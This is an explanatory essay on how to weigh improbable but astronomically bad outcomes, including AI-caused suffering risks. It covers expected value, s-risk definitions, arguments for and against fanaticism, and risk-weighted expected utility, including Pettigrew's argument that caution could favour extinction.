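# Weighing astronomically bad AI outcomes: expected value, personal responsibility and research planning

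## What it means to weigh an unlikely but enormous harm

Some decisions involve an outcome that almost certainly won't happen but would be appallingly bad if it did. A common way to weigh such an outcome is to multiply how bad it would be by its probability, then compare the result with everything else at stake. Some AI researchers have reasoned this way about futures they consider improbable, in which AI systems cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Philosophers disagree about whether the method is sound, and people who take AI risk seriously disagree about how far anyone ought to act on it.

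Jessica Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, from 2015 to 2017. Her post *Occupational Infohazards* is mainly about her own mental breakdown, whose causes others dispute, but it also says that her work at MIRI included thinking about someone causing a future AI to torture astronomical numbers of people. By her account, she and her colleagues thought this was unlikely but bad enough to matter to their decisions. This is one person's recollection, though LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk* also names MIRI among the organisations that investigated how to prevent such outcomes.

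### Expected value

The idea behind the practice is expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an option can turn out in n ways, with values v1 to vn and probabilities p1 to pn that add up to one, then

expected value = p1 × v1 + p2 × v2 + … + pn × vn.

The standard rule in decision theory is to pick the option for which this sum is highest. An introductory article, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, illustrates it with a choice between charities. One charity saves one person for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second will probably save nobody, but 0.01 × 1,000 comes to 10 lives, so by expected value it is ten times as good. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people is also worth 10 lives, and so is a chance of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 people. Plenty of people who are happy with the 1% gamble find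 the last one absurd, since it means letting someone die for a chance that is as good as nil. (Fanaticism is the thesis that the gamble stays worth taking however small the probability gets, provided the stakes are large enough.)

Harms enter the same sum with a minus sign, and preventing them counts as a gain. Suppose a research group can fund only one of two projects. Project A lowers the chance of an outcome with 10^15 victims by one in a billion. Project B spares 10^4 victims for certain, and each victim would suffer equally badly in either case. Then

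- project A spares 10^-9 × 10^15 = 10^6 expected victims;
- project B spares 1 × 10^4 = 10^4 victims.

A is a hundred times better than B by expected value, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If a billion groups, each in a separate world, chose A, on average one would avert the catastrophe and the rest would spend their money without result. The word "expected" is slightly misleading here, because nobody who funds A should expect to spare any victims, let alone a million.

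The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that badness grows in proportion to the number of victims, so that 10^15 victims are a hundred billion times as bad as 10^4. But 10^15 is roughly ten thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, and some decision theories deny that our scale of value should extend that far. The second is that "one in a billion" is a meaningful probability. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so its probability has to express someone's degree of confidence. ThatVagueness matters because the comparison is sensitive to the probability used. At a reduction of one in a hundred billion, A and B are equally good, and at any smaller reduction B is better.

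### What an s-risk is

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Max Daniel gave a similar definition in *S-risks* (2017), a talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on reducing such risks. He illustrated it with a television drama in which a technician breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making it live through months of solitary confinement within a few seconds. Suffering like this would be an s-risk if it happened to a vast population of minds rather than to one.

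Scale is therefore part of the definition of an s-risk. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, reports that farms kill about 70 billion land animals a year and thinks factory farming plausibly accounts for a large share of all the suffering in history. Factory farming still falls outside the definition, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude (Baumann 2018, *A typology of s-risks*). Numbers that large usually depend on the assumptions that civilisation spreads through space and that digital minds can suffer. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the second assumption is philosophically controversial. Without it, many of the AI scenarios lose most or all of their victims.

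Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- **Intended** s-risks, which he calls agential, arise when some agent wants to cause harm. The motive might be sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a wish for vengeance, and in an escalating conflict one side might threaten something terrible to make the other yield.
- **Incidental** s-risks are by-products. An agent pursues some other goal, and the efficient way to reach it happens to involve a great deal of suffering. An AI might, for example, run huge numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology, with simulated people who can suffer.
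- **Natural** s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals starve and fall ill without anyone's doing, and the same could be true on many planets.

Taylor's torture scenario belongs to the intended kind. So does the near miss, in which an AI is built almost to human values but the remaining error makes the result worse than extinction. DiGiovanni counts the near miss as intended because the AI itself would aim at the suffering, even though its builders wanted the opposite. A nearly successful AI would have suffering written into its goals, and an error could make it try to increase suffering instead of reducing it. An AI with goals remote from ours would have no particular interest in suffering.

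People who write about s-risks take some kinds more seriously than others. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nothing we observe suggests that life is common in the universe. Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose ultimate goal was to create suffering, and worried mostly about accidents and conflict. Baumann also warns against reading too much into any vivid example. He offers his scenarios as informed guesses and suspects that together they might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, much as a medieval scholar listing future dangers would have missed the atomic bomb.

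The definition of an s-risk is also disputed. Imagine a civilisation spread across many galaxies in which almost everyone flourishes, and each year one person in 100 billion has a headache. With enough people, the headaches could add up to more suffering than Earth has ever contained. If scale is the only test, this future is an s-risk, and so is one in which everyone is tortured all the time. That seems a bad way to use a word meant to pick out catastrophes. Daniel's wording excludes the headaches by requiring "severe" suffering, but rare severe suffering raises the same problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an article by Althaus and Gloor, gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. Only one being is unhappy for every ten billion happy ones, yet the total misery exceeds anything in history.

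The group has since changed its definition, in part because the old one could suggest that a mostly wonderful future ought to be prevented. In the article's current version (last edited in 2019), the suffering must be significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that our actions could affect. This helps, but whether an event is an s-risk now depends on what else a person believes. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a future with 10^35 suffering beings already expects 10^33 of them, and 10^25 is only one hundred-millionth of that. For someone who gives such a future no chance at all, the same 10^25 could be the largest danger they foresee. Learning about one danger can therefore lead a person to stop counting another as an s-risk, even though the second danger has not changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still uses the scale-based sense, describing s-risks as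 involving suffering that could vastly exceed all suffering in human history.

The label "s-risk" makes no difference to the arithmetic of projects A and B, because it doesn't specify how many victims there are or how much each of them suffers. The 10^15 victims in the example are few by the standards of this literature. The unhappy minority in Althaus and Gloor's mostly happy future is ten billion times larger.

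### The chance of the outcome and the difference one person makes

"Unlikely" can describe either the outcome or one's own influence on it. Only the difference in probability, meaning how much one person's or project's action changes the chance of an outcome, enters the comparison of A with B. Project A might lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999999%, or from two in a billion to one in a billion. The first world is far more dangerous, but A prevents exactly 10^6 expected victims in both. The overall probability matters here only because it limits how much risk a project can remove.

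One person's chance of making a difference can be far smaller than the group's chance of success. Philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) examines whether people who ignore very small probabilities can also ignore the far future. A summary of the paper describes an asteroid heading for Earth that many separate defences could be launched to stop. Any single defence will probably make no difference, but a large number of them would almost certainly succeed. To use invented figures, suppose each defence independently has a 1% chance of stopping the asteroid. With 500 defences, the chance that at least one works is about 99.3%. But the last of the 500 matters only if it succeeds and the other 499 fail, which has a probability of about one in 15,000. If every crew decided not to launch because its own contribution was negligible, the asteroid would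 hit.

Kosonen thinks work on existential risk resembles this. The summary estimates, conservatively by its own description, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the chance of human extinction by at least one in 100,000. If the effect were proportional to the money, $100,000 would reduce it by one in a billion, the same figure as in project A. The estimate is a judgement that no one has been able to test, and it doesn't apply to s-risks because it concerns extinction. It does show that such small probabilities keep coming up because each contributor's share of the effect is tiny, even when the collective effort is worthwhile.

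People also take actions in ordinary life that are very unlikely to change the outcome. Even in a wide-open election, any one vote is very unlikely to be decisive. In a series of posts on tiny probabilities of vast utilities, Daniel Kokotajlo groups voting with fastening a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. He argues that it is hard to find a principle that would rule out the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also ruling out these actions.

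One project can also have different effects on different catastrophes. Daniel points out that disaster shelters may lower the chance of extinction but, to a first approximation, don't affect how well the future goes if people survive. A guarantee that a superintelligent AI would switch itself off after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction but would rule out suffering that lasts longer than that. A project can even reduce one risk while increasing another. DiGiovanni doubts that work on aligning AI with human values reliably reduces s-risks, because progress that stops short of success could make a near miss more likely.

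### Three separate questions

Taylor's post makes three claims close together: that the torture scenario was relevant to decisions at MIRI, that she came to see herself as "potentially responsible for astronomical amounts of harm", and that thinking about such scenarios was part of her job. These claims answer different questions, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

Whether the outcome counts in the decision depends on the rule for choosing. Someone who maximises expected value counts project A's catastrophe in full, multiplied by one in a billion. Someone who treats a chance that small as zero gives A no value and funds B. Neither position implies anything about guilt or careers.

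*How far is an individual responsible for it?* Suppose the group funds B, and a member later reflects that A would have spared a million expected victims. The formula can't settle whether she has wronged a million people, because it ranks options and has no term for fault. It counts a harm she causes, a harm she fails to prevent and a harm a stranger inflicts with her research as the same loss if the numbers are the same. Most ordinary thinking about responsibility distinguishes them, and in Taylor's scenario "someone" causes the AI to torture, not necessarily the researcher. One can therefore accept that A was the better choice but deny that choosing B made her answerable for the catastrophe. Conversely, a person who rejects expected value may still think it wrong to knowingly add to a terrible danger, however slightly.

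Daniel's talk argues that the severity of s-risks is not enough to make preventing them the best choice for a research plan. That conclusion would follow if the best thing to do were to prevent the worst risks, but Daniel rejects this premise. S-risks are the worst by definition in how many they affect and how badly, but a sensible choice of work also depends on how probable they are, how tractable (whether anything can be done about them) and how neglected (whether others are already working on them). Daniel notes that if nobody could reduce them, there would be no sense in trying.

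According to DiGiovanni, a fuller case for prioritizing s-risks needs three premises. The first is that people should focus on the long-term future and can predictably improve it. The second is that reducing intense suffering is among the most important moral aims. The third is that the most effective way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. This third premise assumes that a few factors that people alive now can influence account for much of the expected suffering. It also assumes that moving from a worst case to a typical future prevents many times more suffering than moving from a typical future to one without suffering. Someone can doubt any of these claims and still give full weight to the catastrophe in project A.

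The quality of the estimate also matters more for a plan than for a textbook choice. If A's true effect is one in a trillion, it spares 1,000 expected victims, a tenth as many as B. No one at the start of a project could tell one in a trillion from one in a billion. So a group might accept that the catastrophe counts, do the calculation honestly, and still refuse to let years of work depend on the result.

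## The view that any probability counts if the harm is large enough

Project A has one chance in a billion of working. Someone who accepts fanaticism would still prefer it to project B if the chance fell to one in 10^100, provided the catastrophe were bad enough. Some philosophers defend this view despite its name, and their best arguments don't assume that anyone should maximise expected value.

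### Gains and losses

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, separates a claim about gains from a claim about losses:

- Positive Fanaticism: for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that having y with probability p is better than having x for sure.
- Negative Fanaticism: for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite loss y such that having x for sure is better than having y with probability p.

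Let ≻ mean "is better than", and let (y, p) be the gamble that brings y with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. Positive Fanaticism means that for every gain x and every p > 0, there is a gain y such that (y, p) ≻ x. Negative Fanaticism means that for every loss x and every p > 0, there is a loss y such that x ≻ (y, p). In both cases y may depend on p, so a smaller probability may need a larger gain or loss.

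In Russell's everyday example about losses, Kayla has a cough that is very probably an allergy. She stays away from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. She accepts a sure disappointment to avoid a small chance of something much worse, and most people would think her sensible. Under Negative Fanaticism, a sacrifice of any size is justified to avoid even the smallest chance of a loss, as long as the loss is bad enough.

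Negative Fanaticism is a much stronger claim than the example suggests. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) points out that only the differences between outcomes matter, so the result that "changes nothing" could be a world full of flourishing people. Negative Fanaticism would then require people to choose a certain, very bad future over an almost certain paradise that carried a tiny risk of something terrible enough. Even so, many people find the negative thesis less counterintuitive than the positive one. Accepting a certain loss to avoid a disaster resembles buying insurance, whereas giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a better one resembles buying a lottery ticket.

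### The spectrum argument

The simplest argument for fanaticism moves from a certain harm to a tiny risk in many small steps. It starts by assuming that the 10^4 victims whom project B would spare will certainly suffer. A 99% chance that 10^5 people suffer equally badly looks worse, because the probability is only a hundredth lower and ten times as many people are at risk. Each further step cuts the probability by another 1% of its value and multiplies the number of victims by ten again.

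| Steps taken | Victims | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^4 | 100% |
| 1 | 10^5 | 99% |
| 2 | 10^6 | 98.01% |
| 100 | 10^104 | 36.6% |
| 500 | 10^504 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 10^1004 | 0.0043% |

If each step makes things worse, the last row is worse than the first, so a chance of about 4 in 100,000 of an immense harm is worse than 10^4 victims for certain. The argument can continue past 1,000 steps. After 2,062 steps the probability is below one in a billion, and more steps will take it below any level above zero, which leads to Negative Fanaticism.

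The argument needs two premises. The first is transitivity, which means that if the second row is worse than the first and the third is worse than the second, then the third is worse than the first, and so on down the table. The second is a trade-off principle, whose version for gains Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. In the version for losses, there is some fixed proportion (here 1%) by which the probability can always be cut, and a large enough increase in the harm will still make things worse overall. The proportion has to be fixed because if each cut could be much smaller than the one before, the probability might level off at, say, 20% and never get close to zero.

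Neither premise is easy to give up. Suppose someone accepts the trade-off principle but rejects transitivity, because she thinks the last row is much better than the first. If she starts in the last row and is offered the steps in reverse, she will accept each one, because it cuts the number of victims to a tenth and raises the probability only very slightly, which she considers an improvement. After 1,000 steps she has exchanged a risk that would almost certainly have harmed no one for 10^4 certain victims, which she herself considers much worse.

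Someone who rejects the trade-off principle will refuse one of these reverse steps. She would rather keep the larger harm than accept a slightly higher probability of the smaller one, even if the smaller harm were a trillionth of the size. Wilkinson concedes that this might seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, so he treats the spectrum argument as his weakest.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

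In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) turn the same reasoning into a choice between three unattractive kinds of theory. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

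On a *reckless* theory, the whole series of exchanges is worth making. (Recklessness is nearly the same as Positive Fanaticism.) On a *timid* theory, at least one such exchange is not worth making, however large the new prize. On a *non-transitive* theory, every exchange can be worth making even though the last ticket is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these features, and that this also holds when the tickets bring years of suffering.

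They also argue against timidity without simply appealing to the trade-off principle. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This seems clearly better, since a winner will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst will save one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes in total, a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10^1003 people and a 1% chance of saving nobody. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9% in return for a vastly larger prize, which is the sort of trade a timid person turns down.

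Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend for losses. A natural way to be timid about losses is to hold that badness has a floor, so that past some point more suffering makes almost no difference. But another year of a terrible life doesn't seem to matter less because many terrible years came before it. A floor also leads to strange choices when the probabilities are perfectly ordinary. To adapt one of their examples, suppose 10^10 years of suffering is already very close to the floor, and consider two bets on a fair coin:

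| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10^10 years of suffering | 1 hour of happiness |
| Bet 2 | 10^80 years of suffering | 1 hour and 1 second of happiness |

The difference between 10^10 and 10^80 years counts for less than one second of happiness when outcomes are close enough to the floor. Bet 2 therefore ranks higher, but few people would take it.

Our intuitions about tiny probabilities may be worthless. Wilkinson cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in 1,000,000, and in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people often treat 1% as zero, their discomfort about one in a billion isn't strong evidence against fanaticism. But the spectrum argument relies on judgements about numbers as large as 10^504 victims, which nobody can picture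 either.

### Scale, Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's other arguments are meant to show that rejecting fanaticism commits people to something worse. One of them concerns scale. Suppose someone holds that no one-in-a-billion risk, however terrible, is worse than 10^4 certain victims. If they think some such risk is worse than one certain victim, multiplying every harm by 10^4 reverses their verdict, although the choice has the same structure. If they think no such risk is worse than even the slightest certain harm, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no catastrophe at the lower one is worse than a pinprick at the higher one.

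According to the Egyptology Objection, if there is a limit to how bad the world can be, the importance of a new harm depends on past events that nobody can change, because they affect how close the world already is to that limit. If ancient Egypt contained enough misery, torturing a million people today would hardly make the world worse. A research group might then need to know how much people suffered in ancient Egypt before choosing between projects A and B. Philosophers had already used this objection against the theory that the value of a population depends on the average quality of all lives, and Wilkinson extends it to theories that reject fanaticism.

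A natural reply is to adopt what he calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every possible outcome never changes which option is better. The facts about Egypt then can't affect which option is better, but uncertainty about them still can. This leads to the Indology Objection, named after the study of Indian history and culture. Its example is the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Archaeologists know even less about it than about Egypt.

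To apply the objection to losses, suppose someone thinks that a certain loss of 10 units is no better than a 1-in-1,000 risk of an immense loss, however immense. She then includes the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, which neither option affects but about which she is very uncertain. Her uncertainty is wide enough if it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, with a scale of 10,000 units. For a level in the middle of the curve, the certain loss makes the world's total value about 0.03 percentage points more likely to fall below that level, while the risk makes it about 0.05 percentage points more likely. If the immense loss is large enough, the risk also raises this probability by more than the certain loss does at every other level.

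The principle of stochastic dominance then applies. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Even many critics of expected value accept this. The person therefore has to conclude that the certain loss is better after all. But suppose she could spend years on excavations and learn exactly how well life went in the Indus Valley. Whatever she found, Background Independence would return her to her original view that the certain loss is no better. She already knows what she would think if she were better informed, yet she has to judge otherwise now. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism and concludes that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

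### Why Russell remains undecided

Russell finds neither the Indology argument nor a related one from Beckstead and Thomas persuasive. Both are appealing because of the general principles behind them, but he shows that those principles create problems for fanaticism itself.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid people must let their choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies. That dependence violates Separability, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant gamble to both. To test this principle, Russell imagines that someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Gamble W produces 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each outcome has one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either X or Y. Separability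 then implies that W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

But Russell can use an extra coin to link X and Y. If it lands heads, X produces 1 life and Y produces one less than twice W's number. If it lands tails, they swap. Each gamble keeps its original probabilities, and together they always produce exactly twice W's number, the same as two copies of W. Separability therefore implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the result is the same in every case. If only the number of happy lives matters, we must reject either Separability or stochastic dominance, and Russell keeps stochastic dominance.

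The Indology argument has a similar problem. It assumes that if, whatever we learned, one option wouldn't be better than another, then it isn't better now. Yet fanaticism allows gambles that are better than every one of their own possible results, a feature behind the St. Petersburg argument against it. Suppose one such gamble is slightly better than another. Once we learn how the better gamble turned out, its result is always worse than the other gamble, which we haven't yet played. The first gamble is therefore better now, even though it would stop being better whatever we learned, so Wilkinson's premises can't all be true.

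Restricting the principles to cases with finitely many possibilities repairs both arguments, and they then support fanaticism again. Russell doubts that we should trust the restricted principles. If distant events are irrelevant to our choices, why would they be irrelevant only when the number of possibilities is finite? He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that every consistent position he has found is very strange.

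One of his models is particularly awkward for anyone who hopes to be fanatical about neither gains nor losses. In it, the utility of n happy lives is −2^(−n), which rises from −1 towards 0 as n grows. This limits how good an outcome can be, so Positive Fanaticism is false. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so events in Egypt can't change the ranking. The same formula covers unhappy lives if they count as negative values of n. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −2^10, eleven have −2^11, and each additional one doubles the badness. Badness therefore has no limit, and Negative Fanaticism follows. Because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of 40 unhappy lives would be worse than ten unhappy lives for certain. Hardly anyone would accept that, but the model shows that a limit on how much good outcomes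 count doesn't guarantee a limit for bad ones.

### A defence based on rescues

A more recent defence starts from what is good for each person. In *Saving Fanaticism* (forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), Kowalczyk imagines a volcano that threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four. The captain of the only rescue boat can try to reach only one island. She would certainly reach the small one but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one.

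Suppose she has lost the address book and doesn't know who lives where, so each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If she heads for the small island, each person has a 1 in 5 chance of survival, or 3 in 15. If she heads for the large island, each has a chance of 1/3 × 4/5, or 4 in 15. Everyone's prospects are better if she tries the large island, so that seems the better choice. Now suppose she finds the address book. The number of people she might save and the probability of saving them are unchanged, and it shouldn't matter who they are, so the large island must still be the better choice.

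The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the small island has n people, the large one has m, and the probability of reaching the large one is p, everyone's chances are better with the large island whenever p × m is greater than n. For any n and any p above zero, some m is large enough. This conclusion matches expected value, but the argument doesn't assume that people should maximise it. Kowalczyk adds that individuals could even ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives, since the argument only requires them to prefer a higher chance of survival to a lower one.

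It also works for threats. If the choice is between one certain death and a one-in-three risk of four other deaths, and nobody knows which of the five people is in which group, each person's risk of dying is 3 in 15 with the certain death and 4 in 15 with the gamble, so the certain death is better. Applying this to s-risks takes a further step, because Kowalczyk's rescue cases involve a fixed group of people who will each live or die. Most victims of a far-future catastrophe don't exist yet and may never exist, so the idea of giving each of them a better chance is less straightforward.

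There is reason to doubt the argument even for the islands. Suppose that 1,000 people live on the small island and 4,000 on the large one, and that they are the last members of their culture. Heading for the large island gives each of them a better chance of survival, but it also carries a two-in-three chance that nobody survives and the culture disappears. A captain who wants to make sure that someone survives could understandably choose the small island. The argument assumes that an option that is better for every individual is also better overall, but this is false if it is rational to care about the fate of the group as well as each person's chances.

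Another problem, which Kowalczyk raises himself, is that his premises contradict each other when infinitely many people could be involved. He compares this with Galileo's puzzle about whether there are as many square numbers as whole numbers. There seem to be fewer squares, because most whole numbers aren't squares, but every whole number can be paired with its own square, which suggests that there are equally many. These two good tests of "as many as" agree for finite collections but can give different answers for infinite ones. Kowalczyk thinks "better" may likewise be indeterminate in infinite cases, while every reasonable way of making it precise still supports fanaticism in finite ones. This would answer the charge that restricting the premises to finite cases is arbitrary, though he presents it only as a sketch.

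He also gives a sympathetic explanation of why fanatical choices feel wrong. Suppose a reliable expert tells someone that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is more than one life saved for certain. But if the probability estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number might be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A rational person would then be unsure whether donating was better than saving one life for certain, even if she accepted fanaticism.

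### What fanaticism leaves open

None of these arguments shows that any actual outcome is bad enough to outweigh a particular certain harm. Fanaticism implies that for each probability *some* loss would be bad enough, but it doesn't specify how bad. The losses in the table quickly become absurdly large. By the 76th step, when the probability is still about 47%, there are 10^80 victims, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

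Project A involves only 10^15 victims and a one-in-a-billion chance. The same 2,062 cuts of 1% in probability lead from 10^4 certain victims to project A if the number of victims grows by only about 1.24% at each step. So someone would have to agree that 1.24% more victims always outweighs a 1% cut in probability. Under expected value, the break-even point is about 1.01%. A person could accept fanaticism, require a tenfold increase at every step, and still choose project B without contradicting herself. The case for A therefore depends on weighing probability against harm almost exactly as expected value does.

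Like expected value, fanaticism doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. Kowalczyk defends it as a claim about which option is best, and notes that a parallel argument about what people ought to do would need a more controversial form of transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas also don't commit to the view that people ought always to choose the best prospect.

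## The view that the worst outcomes deserve extra weight

In an expected value calculation, a 1% chance of losing something counts exactly as much as a 1% chance of gaining something equally good. Many people think the loss should count for more. Some are cautious and care more about avoiding the worst result of a gamble than about getting the best one. Others think that suffering matters more than happiness, even when the outcome is certain. A person can accept either reason without the other.

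### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a decision rule that allows for caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains it with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species to 49, but it seems reasonable for Sheila to choose the first. With no diminishing returns to explain that choice, her reason is that she doesn't want to risk seeing none.

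Risk-weighted expected utility represents this attitude with a function r. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with values u1 to un, and let Pi be the probability of getting ui or something better. Then

risk-weighted expected utility = u1 + r(P2) × (u2 − u1) + r(P3) × (u3 − u2) + … + r(Pn) × (un − un−1).

The sum starts with the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. This function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person has a function such as r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that may not happen. With this function, Sheila's risky reserve scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, below 49.

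Suppose now that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a good future worth +1 and a 40% chance of a bad one worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so survival is better. With r(p) = p², it scores

−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.28,

which is worse than extinction. The cautious person agrees with everyone else about how good each future is and how likely it is, but she gives the bad future a weight of 64% instead of 40%. She would need the chance of a good future to be above 71% before she preferred survival.

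The same function roughly doubles the weight of a worst outcome that has one chance in a billion, but cuts the weight of an equally unlikely best outcome to one in a billion billion. The choice between projects A and B therefore depends on whether the research group is cautious about how the world goes or about its own achievements. If it is cautious about how the world goes, and the catastrophe is both unlikely and the worst thing that could happen, A counts as sparing about two million victims and beats B by 200 to one. If it is cautious about its own achievements, A is a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing 10^15 people, which scores 10^-18 × 10^15, or a thousandth of one victim, and B wins easily. Pettigrew and his critics apply the rule to how well the world goes, but a researcher who hates the thought of a wasted career might well apply it to her own achievements.

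Some philosophers object that cautious people can end up with less than they could have had for certain. Suppose Sheila chooses between her two reserves on Monday, and the risky one has 100 new species only if the migration hasn't started. On Tuesday she gets a similar choice, except that the risky reserve has 100 only if the migration has started. If she plays safe both times she sees 98 species, but if she takes both risks she is sure to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows on Monday that both choices are coming, she can plan for the pair and take both risks. If she doesn't know, Pettigrew argues, her loss is no more embarrassing than that of someone who maximises expected value, makes a bet, changes her mind when new evidence arrives, and makes a second bet that guarantees an overall loss.

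### Caution on behalf of other people

Sheila risks only her own holiday, but Buchak thinks we should be more careful when a risk falls on someone else. She argues that unless we know the person's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her view, if most people prefer chocolate ice cream, we can buy it for an acquaintance even though a sizable minority would prefer vanilla. But we shouldn't impose a risk on the acquaintance just because most people would accept it, if a sizable minority wouldn't.

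Pettigrew supports a weaker version with the case of a roped party of eight climbers. The leader has to decide whether to attempt a section where her fall would drag everyone down, and she has no time to ask the others. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree on the odds and on how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the more cautious members deserve extra weight. He doesn't give them a veto, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens find the danger unacceptable. He also limits the principle to cases where someone could be harmed. Someone who books a holiday in a city that could be good or wonderful wrongs nobody, even if a cautious companion would have preferred somewhere reliably very good.

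According to Pettigrew, Buchak applied her theory to the long-term future in a 2019 lecture and concluded that preventing extinction should take priority over improving the health of people alive now, which should in turn take priority over raising the chance of a wonderful future. Pettigrew uses the same theory to reach a much more disturbing conclusion about extinction.

### How caution can favour extinction

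Longtermism is the view that our most urgent priorities are to make humanity's future long and to improve the lives people will lead in it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts for the sake of argument that a future's value is its total human pleasure minus its total human pain. One unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. In his best case, ten billion people live like this for a billion years, and in his worst case, the same number live in misery for just as long. The last column below gives the weight of each future for someone with r(p) = p^1.5. Such a person is fairly mildly cautious. They would take 36 new species for certain over an even chance of 100, but would not take 35.

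| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | +10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | +10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew supposes that a donation to an imaginary Happy Future Fund would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raise the other three probabilities in proportion. The donation adds about a billion units of expected value, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But for the cautious person, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donation lowers her score by about nine million. She would score higher by giving to the Quiet End Foundation,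 another imaginary charity, which works to end humanity painlessly.

Experiments suggest that most people are averse to risk, and Pettigrew expects this to remain true. If morality also requires us to adopt the attitudes to risk of the people our choices affect, with extra weight for the cautious, then even a donor who enjoys risk would have to choose cautiously, and might have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

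Pettigrew intends this as a challenge to longtermism and doesn't advise anyone to act on it. He expects many readers to conclude that one of the longtermist assumptions must be false, but he remains agnostic himself. One response is that art and science add value to a happy future and nothing comparable adds badness to a miserable one. He finds such adjustments somewhat ad hoc.

The numbers are also easy to dispute, because nobody can estimate the probability of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten. If that probability were one in 100 million instead of one in ten million, and the rest of the table stayed much the same, the cautious person would support the Happy Future Fund after all.

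### Replies to Pettigrew

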